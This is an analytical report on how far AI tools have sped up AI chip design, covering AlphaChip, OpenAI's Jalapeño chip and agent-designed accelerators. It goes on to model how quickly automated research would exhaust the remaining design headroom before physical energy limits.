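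The table lists the shortest useful cycle for each activity. The times for simulation, layout and software tuning are rough estimates.

| Activity | Where feedback comes from | Shortest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Workload study | Computer | Hours |
| Architecture simulation | Computer | Minutes to hours |
| RTL verification | Computer | Hours for a round of tests, weeks for the last gaps |
| Emulation | Computer (FPGAs) | Minutes to days |
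| Layout and final checks | Computer | Days |
| Number-format trials | Computer (training runs) | Hours, or about three months at full scale |
| First chips or a respin | Silicon | 8 to 12 weeks, less with priority |
| High-temperature tests | Silicon | 3 to 7 days once chips arrive |
| Software tuning on the real chip | Computer, but needs silicon | Days |
| Guess about future models | Customers | More than 18 months |
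| Full pass of a new 2 nm process, for comparison | Silicon | About four months |

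## How much has AI sped up accelerator design so far?

Most chip design work is done on computers, and AI systems already do part of it. Google has used them to help design its TPUs since 2020, and OpenAI credits its own models with helping to finish its first chip unusually quickly. AI could shorten the schedule, shrink the circuits, write faster software for the chip or invent a better architecture. The evidence is much stronger for some of these gains than for others.

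### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaChip arranges the blocks of a chip on the die. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time and receives a score for the finished layout. Through reinforcement learning, it learns to make choices that score well. After training on blocks from older TPUs, it lays out a new one in hours, while engineers need weeks or months. Engineers still decide what each block does. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three TPU generations. By the company's own figures, these layouts needed 3.2% less wire than its engineers' layouts on the TPU v5e and 6.2% less on Trillium.

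Researchers disagree about whether AlphaChip beats other layout software. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, generally did better. AlphaChip's developers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on old process nodes. Those are serious flaws in a replication, but Google measured its wire savings against its own engineers' layouts, which doesn't show how AlphaChip compares with the best rival software. There is better evidence that AlphaChip saves Google weeks of work, since the company kept using it on more blocks.

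AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, is a coding agent that rewrites a program many times, tests each version and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it simplified an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in a forthcoming TPU by removing unnecessary bits, and Google's designers checked the change and adopted it. In its paper that year, Google gave no figure for the saving and acknowledged that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

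A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the AlphaEvolve agent as a regular tool for optimizing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says one circuit it designed was counterintuitive but so efficient that it was built into the chip. There is still no figure for the area or power saved. The only comparison with human effort is for cache replacement, the rules for which data a small, fast memory should discard. AlphaEvolve found better rules in two days, while an earlier human effort had taken months.

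### How long Jalapeño took

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs language models but doesn't train them. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design, with help from Broadcom on connectivity and other areas. Broadcom, which has long built custom chips for other companies, also handled the silicon implementation. The electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

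OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. But the nine months begin fairly late in the project. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live account of OpenAI's conference talk in August, counts them from the first RTL. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring. Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, mentions also hearing a figure of 19 months.

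| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run OpenAI's models in the lab |
| August 2026 | Benchmark results, with a revised version in the factory |
| End of 2026 | First deployment, in limited numbers |
| 2027 | Volume production, mostly late in the year |

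The date for the first RTL is the tape-out date minus nine months.

Design times are comparable only if they start at the same stage. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from RTL to tape-out at 14 to 16 months, so OpenAI and Broadcom saved roughly five to seven months. The lead is smaller and less certain when counted from the first hiring. Jalapeño took 16 months from that point, two to eight months less than the one and a half to two years that Tom's Hardware gives as the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch.

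How much of this saving came from AI is unknown. OpenAI itself also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one custom chip to the next. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging such chips need, much of it for Google's TPUs. Shan and colleagues also cite a strong team, pragmatic design decisions and a lot of money.

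Engineers start hundreds of agents in the evening to work on verification, chip area and timing closure (making every signal arrive within its clock cycle), according to Ho, who also coauthored the AlphaChip work. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, adjust the design tools' settings and try again. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI in chip design, the final checks before tape-out still used the industry's standard software.

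OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the time this saved. The nearest thing is a comment by its president, Greg Brockman, about one part of the work. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that the team took components that people had already optimized and "pour[ed] compute into" them, and that the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) also puts the effect on the schedule at weeks. If circuit optimization saved weeks out of five to seven months, either the verification agents saved much more or most of the speed came from the people and Broadcom.

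### Smaller circuits

Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance reduced the area of Jalapeño's matrix engines by 10% and its vector units by 8% compared with the engineers' own versions. The new blocks also used less power and met their timing requirements more easily, though OpenAI did not specify the voltage and temperature used for these comparisons.

The whole chip shrinks by less than 10%, because memories, wiring and connections to other chips take up much of the die. If the matrix engines took up 40% of the die and the vector units 10%, for example, the chip would shrink by about 5%. OpenAI used the space for more arithmetic units. If each matrix engine is 10% smaller, at most 11% more of them fit in the same area. At the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, NVIDIA's top chips gain 11% in 16-bit speed in about two and a half months.

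Individual circuits sometimes improved much more. ServeTheHome reports a 56% improvement over the human baseline for a BF16 multiplier, but doesn't make clear whether this refers to power, speed or area. A matrix engine also contains adders, registers and wiring, so a large gain in the multiplier would mean a smaller gain for the engine as a whole.

The AI tools also seem to have made late changes less risky. The team described circuits in XLS, a higher-level language than ordinary RTL, and ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes up to the day the RTL was frozen. Engineers normally avoid late changes because each one requires more verification.

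OpenAI also had a good simulator, chilisim. Shan and colleagues report that it comes within 5% of the finished hardware, closer than most outside simulators come to NVIDIA's GPUs. But OpenAI could have adjusted the simulator after measuring the real chips, so the 5% may not apply to the predictions it relied on during design. Shan and colleagues also don't credit AI with the simulator's accuracy.

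### Faster software

AI did more for the chip's software. A new chip needs new kernels, and Jalapeño's resemble assembly code, with some about 3,000 lines long. People first made sure the kernels gave correct results, and AI then rewrote them for speed. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the AI-written kernels for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of one model, GPT-OSS, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts.

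The whole model speeds up less than these blocks do. If they took 60% of its running time, it would run 1.25 to 1.36 times as fast. The human versions were also fairly new, because the chip had been in the lab for only a few months, and experts might have improved them with more time. On a GPU whose kernels programmers have tuned for years, the same method would probably yield smaller speedups.

OpenAI brought three open-weight models to high performance on the chip within two months, though it had not planned to run any of them there. One of them, DeepSeek R1, uses a form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in under two weeks at some response speeds, and in eight days the team went from spreading a model over 8 chips to 32. They report that people guided the early kernel work closely and that a newer version of Codex, OpenAI's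 coding agent, later did much more by itself.

### Jalapeño compared with Blackwell

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with NVIDIA's GB200 (Blackwell) and GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The first two columns of ratios come from OpenAI's results. The other two are calculated from published speeds and power ratings.

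| Model | Compared with | Work per watt at peak throughput | Shortest time per request | Work per GPU or chip | Peak 4-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9x | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 1.1x | 2.3x |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7x | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 0.8x | 1.8x |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5x | 1.56 s against 5.31 s | 0.8x | 1.8x |

Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, but less work per chip than an NVIDIA GPU on two of the three models. This is partly because Jalapeño has one compute die, while NVIDIA's GPUs have two, and its power rating is half the GB300's.

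Jalapeño's higher peak speed per watt, shown in the last column, accounts for most of its lead in work per watt. Its peak speed per watt is 1.8 to 2.3 times Blackwell's, so the measured gains at high throughput are no larger than the specifications suggest. But the specifications may overstate the peak speed of the chips that OpenAI tested. Shan and colleagues say the peak speed is for a revised version, B0, which should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the tested version, A0. If the improvement applies to peak speed too, the ratios for A0 would be about 1.4 and 1.8, close to the measured gains.

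Some of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell comes from manufacturing. Jalapeño uses TSMC's N3P process and HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, while Blackwell uses an older process and older memory.

The faster responses are more distinctive. OpenAI also lists throughput gains of 54 to 104 times, but only at Blackwell's fastest response speed, where a Blackwell system can serve very few users at once.

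In these comparisons, both systems generated one token at a time. NVIDIA's systems usually run faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model or an extra part of the main model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. When OpenAI ran DeepSeek R1 with speculative decoding on the GB300 but not on Jalapeño, Jalapeño's lead shrank to 1.5 times the work per watt and 2.2 times the response speed.

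OpenAI supplied all of these numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in the lab and confirmed that the models did as well on a mathematics test as they do on NVIDIA's chips. They did not run the full benchmark suite and had not seen results for AgentX, their test of long conversations with AI agents, which strains memory management much more. The chip works and is competitive, but its lead on realistic agent workloads is still unknown.

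### Comparing chips on the same node

NVIDIA's Rubin is a better comparison than Blackwell because it uses the same process and HBM4 as Jalapeño, and each of its two compute dies is about as large as Jalapeño's. The Rubin figures are for one die and half of the GPU's power and memory. Rubin's bandwidth is calculated from the speed per wire in Shan et al., assuming eight memory stacks with the standard 2,048 data wires each.

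| | Jalapeño (B0) | Rubin, per compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Power rating (watts) | 700 | 900 to 1,150 |
| Peak speed per watt (trillion operations per second) | 19.1 | 15.2 to 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 15.4 | about 9.8 |
| Bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 22 | 8.5 to 11 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 870 | about 1,780 |

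At Rubin's lower power setting, the two chips' peak speeds per watt are nearly equal. At the higher setting, Jalapeño leads by 26%, but part of that lead comes from running at lower power, which any designer can choose by accepting a lower speed. Rubin also does 31% more arithmetic with a die of similar size. So there is no sign that AI assistance gave OpenAI better arithmetic circuits than NVIDIA's, although it may have helped a new team catch up with a very experienced one. NVIDIA may also have used AI on Rubin, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect.

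Jalapeño's clearest advantage over Rubin is memory bandwidth per watt, which is two to two and a half times as high because OpenAI attached more memory to each compute die. With 4-bit weights, Jalapeño needs about 220 simultaneous users to reach its peak speed, while Rubin needs about 440. OpenAI could choose this balance of memory and compute because it knew its own workloads, and the design depended on memory makers having HBM4 ready.

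Data also takes a shorter route. Each group of cores has fast access to its own slice of memory, and a separate network combines results from different groups. Shan and colleagues explain that this reduces the fixed delays that GPUs have to hide by working on larger batches. In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt without speculative decoding than Rubin did with it in the best public results. Since the two chips' peak speeds per watt are close, this lead has to come from keeping the arithmetic units busier. But the Rubin results came from early samples with immature software, so the gap could close.

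Shan and colleagues find that the two produce almost the same number of tokens per dollar. They attribute part of Jalapeño's result to Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than NVIDIA's.

### Two years from tape-out to volume

Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, but OpenAI expects only a small number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually over 2027, with most of the year's output coming at the end. On that schedule, getting from tape-out to large volumes would take about two years, far longer than the nine months before tape-out.

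During this time OpenAI has to test the chips for production, finish the software and prepare datacenters. It also made a revised version of the chip, B0, which was in the factory in August. The first version could run real models at the intended speed and power, so B0 is more an improvement than a fix, but it still requires another manufacturing run.

The project takes about 41 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to large volumes in late 2027. Even on the generous assumption that AI accounts for all of the roughly six months saved before tape-out, it shortened the project by about 13%, from about 47 months.

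NVIDIA was faster after tape-out. According to Shan and colleagues, Rubin reached that stage in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and NVIDIA began shipping systems to customers in August 2026. NVIDIA's established supply chain and experience with earlier products apparently helped more after tape-out than any AI assistance OpenAI had.

### Redwood and other chips designed by agents

People designed most of Jalapeño, and AI improved parts of it. Startups are trying to have AI do most of the design. In August 2026 Architect Labs presented Redwood, an inference accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system produced all of the RTL, the tests and formal proofs, the drivers and the kernels in under two weeks. That time appears to exclude writing the specification.

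Redwood works, but so far only on an FPGA, where it runs at 250 MHz and generates text with small open models such as Qwen. Architect Labs reports that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs, and that its tests covered more than 95% of both the code and the planned situations. That is impressive for two weeks, but the last few percent often take the longest to cover, and a short demonstration can't expose the rarest faults.

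The performance figures are projections. Architect Labs measured the FPGA version, estimated how the same design would perform on Samsung's 8 nm process, and compared this with measurements of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The projected chip has 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and uses 1.9 times less power, which gives it about 3.4 times the performance per watt. Neither an FPGA nor a projection tests the physical layout, where long wires, heat and power delivery can reduce a chip's speed. The analyst Jon Peddie also calls Redwood a prototype and a projection in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (2026).

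Even if the projection is accurate, the gain may come from specialization rather than from AI. Redwood does one job, while the Jetson's GPU has to run many kinds of programs, and a human team that specialized a chip as narrowly might get the same advantage. Redwood does demonstrate a very fast route from a written specification to working RTL. Architect Labs says that most changes to the specification take less than 48 hours to turn into newly verified hardware.

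The startup Verkor has made similar designs. Its VerCore is a complete processor core designed by an AI agent and about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011, according to daily.dev's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. Verkor had tested it in simulation but not manufactured it. The team said that the agent sometimes got lost in debugging, and that the computing power it needed grew faster than the complexity of the design. They estimated that a production-ready chip would still take five to ten experts.

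BriefGlance's *AI Designs AI Chip in 80 Hours, Slashing LLM Memory Usage* describes Verkor's VerTQ, an accelerator that cuts the memory a language model needs for its KV cache by a factor of 4.3. An AI agent designed it in 80 hours. The chip implements TurboQuant, an algorithm Google had announced less than two months earlier, so the agent's contribution was to turn a published idea into a circuit quickly. That could matter a good deal, because models change faster than chips do.

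### Commercial agents and benchmarks

The companies that sell chip design software are now adding their own agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make its platform generally available by the end of 2026. The platform has seven specialized agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. Two days after that report, OpenAI and Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will learn to operate Synopsys' tools directly and revise a design until it meets targets for power, speed and area. Since February, a Siemens toolkit has let general coding agents such as Claude Code run the company's verification software, according to Huxiu's survey.

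None of these announcements includes a measured gain in a finished chip. Sales suggest that customers see some benefit. The startup ChipAgents reports that more than 120 semiconductor companies have deployed its product and that its recurring revenue grew sixfold in the first half of 2026. An industry expert told Huxiu that the chipmaker Analog Devices pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus token charges, and that those charges could grow to around $20 million.

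Chipmakers are careful about adopting new design tools, though. In a typical trial, fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences for 12 to 18 months before the company decides whether to expand its use of the tool. Trials that began in 2026 will therefore mostly finish in 2027 or later.

ChipAgents estimates that verification takes about 60% of engineering time and writing RTL about 25%. If agents doubled the speed of both, the total work would fall by 42%, and the other 15% would make up about a quarter of what was left. The schedule might shrink by less, because some tasks have to wait for others. Huxiu describes one such wait. A circuit that looks better when software first converts it into logic gates often turns out no better after layout, which can take days to reach. Agents can try thousands of small RTL changes overnight, but they get the more reliable feedback from layout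 far more slowly.

Public benchmarks mostly measure the earlier, quicker steps. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (NVIDIA, 2025) contains 783 problems in RTL design, verification and debugging, written by experienced engineers. The best models of mid-2025 solved at most 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt, and tasks that involved verification or reusing existing RTL were especially hard. Those models are now far out of date. Redwood and VerCore suggest that current agents do much better, but each is one successful project chosen by its maker. To show how much time an average chip team can save, a benchmark would need to include failures and cover the design process through layout.

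### Which gains have good evidence

| Kind of gain | Clearest case | Size | Evidence for AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter schedule | Jalapeño, from first RTL to tape-out | 5 to 7 months, from all causes | Weak, because nobody has separated AI from the other causes |
| Smaller circuits | Jalapeño's matrix and vector units | 8% to 10% | Fairly good, though only OpenAI has the details |
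| Faster software | Jalapeño's kernels | 1.5x to 1.8x on selected blocks | Good, with measurements on the real chip |
| New architecture | None | – | None so far |

The last row matters most for the long run, because the largest design gains came from new kinds of circuit and new number formats. Tensor cores raised speed per transistor more than fourfold in one generation, which would take about 14 successive improvements of 11%. No public account credits AI with an idea that produced a comparable gain. Two people wrote Redwood's specification, Google's researchers devised the algorithm behind VerTQ, and Brockman says the models refined parts of Jalapeño that people had already designed. Google's counterintuitive TPU circuit may be the closest to a new idea, but it is one circuit and its benefit is unpublished.

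AI did influence Jalapeño's architecture indirectly. Most accelerators rely on software to decide when to move data into fast memory. Jalapeño's cores instead have a cache and rely on fetching data before they need it, which can cut delays but is harder to predict and tune. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that OpenAI uses Codex to find a good fetching pattern for each matrix size. Human programmers could do this too, but they would have to repeat the tedious work for every new model. OpenAI also gave the chip a simple, predictable structure so that AI could program it. Its architects could therefore choose a design that might have been impractical if people had to write all the software.

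The evidence also lags well behind current models. Jalapeño's designers finished in November 2025, so they worked with models that are now at least a year old, while the faster kernels came from much newer ones. Better AI may explain some of the difference between a 10% smaller circuit and a 1.5-fold faster kernel. OpenAI describes its second-generation chip as deep in development, and its engineers can use current models on it. Futurum Group suggests watching whether it reaches tape-out faster than the first. That would be a better test of AI's effect on the schedule, although a team that has already built one chip should be faster anyway.

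## How soon would the design gains run out under automated research?

If AI systems made chip designers ten times as productive, the designers would also use up the remaining improvements ten times as fast. So how long chip design could keep speeding up AI depends on how much each unit of research achieves and on the headroom, which is the factor of improvement still available before some limit.

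### The chip-technology feedback loop

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI writes better training algorithms and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes lithography machines. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

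Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates the delay in each feedback loop at days to months for software, months for chip technology and years for chip production, which needs new factories. Forethought expects effort to move to chips once software gains diminish, starting with chip designs that existing factories can make.

In its essay on the three types of intelligence explosion, Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs yields about five doublings in the floating-point operations (FLOP) a dollar buys. It also estimates a roughly 65% chance that progress through this loop would accelerate once AI does the research.

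A simple model shows why the size of the return matters. Let $R$ be all the research done so far and $A$ the computing performance per dollar. A return of $r$ means that $A = R^r$. If AI does all the research on a fixed budget, better chips pay for more AI researchers, so the research done per year is proportional to $A$:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA = kR^{\,r}$$

Progress continues at a steady percentage rate when $r$ is 1 and slows down when $r$ is below 1. When $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates, and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(1-1/r)}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 5, that factor is 0.57. If the first doubling took two years, the second would then take 14 months and the third eight months.

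A return of five is high compared with the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite for three areas of AI software research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They still expect software to lead, because a company can deploy a better AI system almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

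The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. In this model, chip research could contribute to explosive growth even if AI did only a small part of it.

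### Why time lags matter

When a model predicts infinite growth, that is a sign it has left something out. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the missing factor is often the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around a feedback loop once. One of the loops he lists is designing better chips for current manufacturing processes.

Ord uses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. After four years there have been infinitely many doublings.

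If making and installing new chips always takes at least a year, the first doubling still takes two years, but the second and every later doubling take one year each. After four years, computers are eight times as fast. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, so performance can't become infinite in that time, however large each improvement is. If each generation multiplies performance by the same factor, growth becomes fast and exponential, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

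Forethought accepts that chips have longer lags than software. It argues that these lags make the chip loops start more gradually, but that the loops could still progress very fast later. A reader objected that better lithography machines often need new factories, and so take longer than the months Forethought allows for chip technology, and the authors agreed. The objection applies much less to a new design made in an existing factory. But even that design spends months in fabrication, and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is expected to take about two years to go from tape-out to large volumes.

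### The return on design alone

Forethought's return of 5 covers chip technology as a whole, including TSMC's and ASML's research. The earlier estimates of design's share allow a rough split between design and manufacturing. If design produced between 43% and 87% of past gains, doubling only the design research would yield between 2.2 and 4.4 doublings. Both are well above 1, so a loop that improved only design could still accelerate.

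That calculation assumes designers would have done as well without better transistors. They probably wouldn't have, since a 28 nm chip with the H100's efficiency per transistor would have had only a nineteenth of the H100's speed. If the manufacturing process stops improving, the return on design research should be lower than history suggests.

The formula $A = R^r$ also has no ceiling. Each further doubling of $A$ requires the same percentage increase in total research, however many doublings came before. The formula describes number formats poorly, because they have only two halvings left, though it may reasonably describe an industry that keeps finding new ways to improve. Ord makes a similar criticism of standard growth models, in which ideas get harder to find but never run out.

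A high return is therefore compatible with a short period of progress. In fact, the higher the return, the sooner researchers reach the ceiling.

### An energy limit for conventional chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates a ceiling for conventional chips, which use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Its three authors, all then at Epoch AI, add up the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them:

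$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\, L\, N\, V^2$$

In the first term, $Q_S$ is the energy per switch and $N_T$ the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the second, $C_L$ is the capacitance per metre of wire, $L$ the average wire length, $N$ the number of wires charged per operation and $V$ the voltage. For each quantity, the researchers chose a range of values that an extremely efficient future chip might reach.

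| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches or wires per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 | Mostly design |
| Energy per switch (attojoules) | At least 100 per logic gate | 0.03 to 1 | New transistors |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 200 | 20 to 200 | New materials or wire shapes |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | About 240 | 12.5 to 190 | Smaller transistors |
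| Voltage | About 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Mostly new transistors |

An attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule. The low end, 30 switches, comes from a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time.

The researchers drew many random combinations from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits. Because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹², so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 200. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, and Epoch AI summarizes the range as 50 to 1,000.

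This ceiling is optimistic for work that uses external memory, because the wire lengths cover only the arithmetic circuits. Loading a 4-bit weight from DRAM takes about 20 picojoules at today's 5 picojoules per bit. At the estimated limit, a multiply-accumulate (MAC) would take 0.0004 picojoules. A chip would have to use each weight about 47,000 times per load for the arithmetic to use as much energy as the load.

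The ceiling is also measured in energy, while Forethought's return is measured in dollars. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Free chips would have made computing only 11 times cheaper. Any further savings would have required cheaper electricity or better energy efficiency.

### The Landauer limit

Physics allows far greater energy efficiency than conventional chips can reach. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which limits computers at room temperature to about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought uses the principle to estimate how far chips could improve with entirely new technology.

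An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then

$$\frac{3\times10^{20}\ \text{erasures per joule}}{10\ \text{erasures per operation}} = 3\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per joule}$$

In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule and could become about three million times more efficient, a gain of about 6.5 orders of magnitude. It counts only about two of those orders of magnitude as possible within the current paradigm, citing Epoch AI's estimate.

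Most of the gap between three million and 200 comes from what ordinary circuits need in practice. If 30 transistors have to switch for a 4-bit operation, the square rule gives 120 for an 8-bit one. With one erasure per switch, the headroom falls from three million to 250,000. To switch reliably, a transistor also needs about 10 to 300 times the theoretical minimum energy, according to Epoch AI's range. That reduces the headroom to a factor of 800 to 25,000, before counting any wires.

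Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information. It would require very different circuits. Epoch AI's estimate excludes it, along with analog, optical and in-memory computing.

### How the number of bits changes the answer

Headroom estimates can easily mix number formats. Forethought compared a figure of 10¹³ operations per joule with a limit it calculated for 8-bit numbers, but that figure was about what Blackwell could do with 4-bit numbers in 2025. At 8 bits, Blackwell did only about 4 × 10¹². NVIDIA's newer Rubin comes close to 10¹³ at 8 bits, so the comparison is now fair.

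The table compares Rubin with both limits at the same precision. It uses Rubin's peak speeds without sparsity and its lower power setting of 1,800 watts. For Forethought's method, it assumes 20 erasures at 16 bits and 5 at 4 bits.

| Precision | Rubin (operations per joule) | Headroom to Epoch AI's limit | Headroom to the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 130x | 7 million |
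| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10¹² | 120x | 3 million |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240x | 3 million |

The 4-bit headroom is twice the 8-bit headroom because halving the bits allows four times as many operations per joule in Epoch AI's model, while going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the speed on Rubin.

Comparing an H100 at 16 bits with the limit at 4 bits would give a factor of about 3,400. A factor of 16 comes from the shorter format, and chipmakers have already achieved part of that gain. Combining Epoch AI's factor of 200 with a separate forecast for shorter numbers would count the format gain twice unless the 200 is for a fixed precision.

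### How much of the headroom belongs to design?

Most of the quantities in Epoch AI's model depend on transistors and materials. Designers mainly control the number of switches and wires per operation.

The same researchers estimate how much of that number is overhead. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. The researchers assume that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, so the H100 uses roughly ten times as many.

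That probably overstates how much energy a better design could save, because many of the extra transistors are in memories, where few switch in any one cycle. According to NVIDIA's energy breakdown for an accelerator, eliminating everything except arithmetic would only double the efficiency.

Epoch AI's formula gives a result between the two. With today's wires and voltage, charging one wire takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. If a 4-bit operation charges 300 wires, the middle of the range, a 16-bit operation takes about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The H100 takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, six times as much. The estimate leaves out the transistors' own energy, and the number of wires could be ten times higher or lower, so it is only a rough check.

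At a fixed precision, better design with today's transistors might improve energy efficiency by a factor of 2 to 10. The remaining factor of 20 to 100 in Epoch AI's estimate needs new transistors, materials or wiring, and developing those requires experiments in a factory. Savings from lower voltage come partly from design and partly from these new technologies. Designers can lower the voltage on existing chips, and going from 0.7 to 0.46 volts cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 2.3 but requires more silicon.

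Transistors may also stop improving. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all progress in plain 32-bit speed. If transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of an atom, the model predicts that this speed will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's L40 reached about 90 trillion in 2022.

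The forecast leaves out tensor cores and chips with several layers of transistors, so it doesn't directly predict a limit on AI performance. But it suggests when designers might stop getting more transistors in the same area. After that, each new circuit would have to replace an old one or use additional silicon.

### An illustration of how long the gains would last

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Dally's factors for number formats, complex instructions and sparsity multiply to 400 over ten years, or 1.82x a year. The natural logarithm of 1.82 is about 0.6. If research runs $s$ times as fast as it did in that decade and new designs take a year to reach users, the time until the headroom $H$ runs out is

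$$t = \frac{\ln H}{0.6\,s} + 1\ \text{year}$$

The table uses three values for the headroom. A factor of 4 could come from doubling energy efficiency and getting another doubling from shorter numbers and busier arithmetic units. A factor of 10 matches Epoch AI's rough estimate of the H100's overhead. A factor of 30 adds a threefold gain from shrinking weights toward their minimum bit width, which is plausible mainly for inference.

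| Headroom | Today's research speed | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10x | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 30x | 6.7 years | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |

The amount of headroom changes the timeline by more than three years at today's speed, but by about four months at ten times that speed, because the manufacturing lag then takes up most of the time. With a two-year lag like Jalapeño's, every figure in the table would be a year longer.

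Using 400x as the starting rate probably underestimates how long the gains would last, because it is the highest estimate of what design contributed. The cautious estimate for the H100 was a factor of 59 in ten years, or 1.5x a year. At that rate, tenfold headroom would last 6.6 years at today's research speed, but only 1.6 years at ten times that speed.

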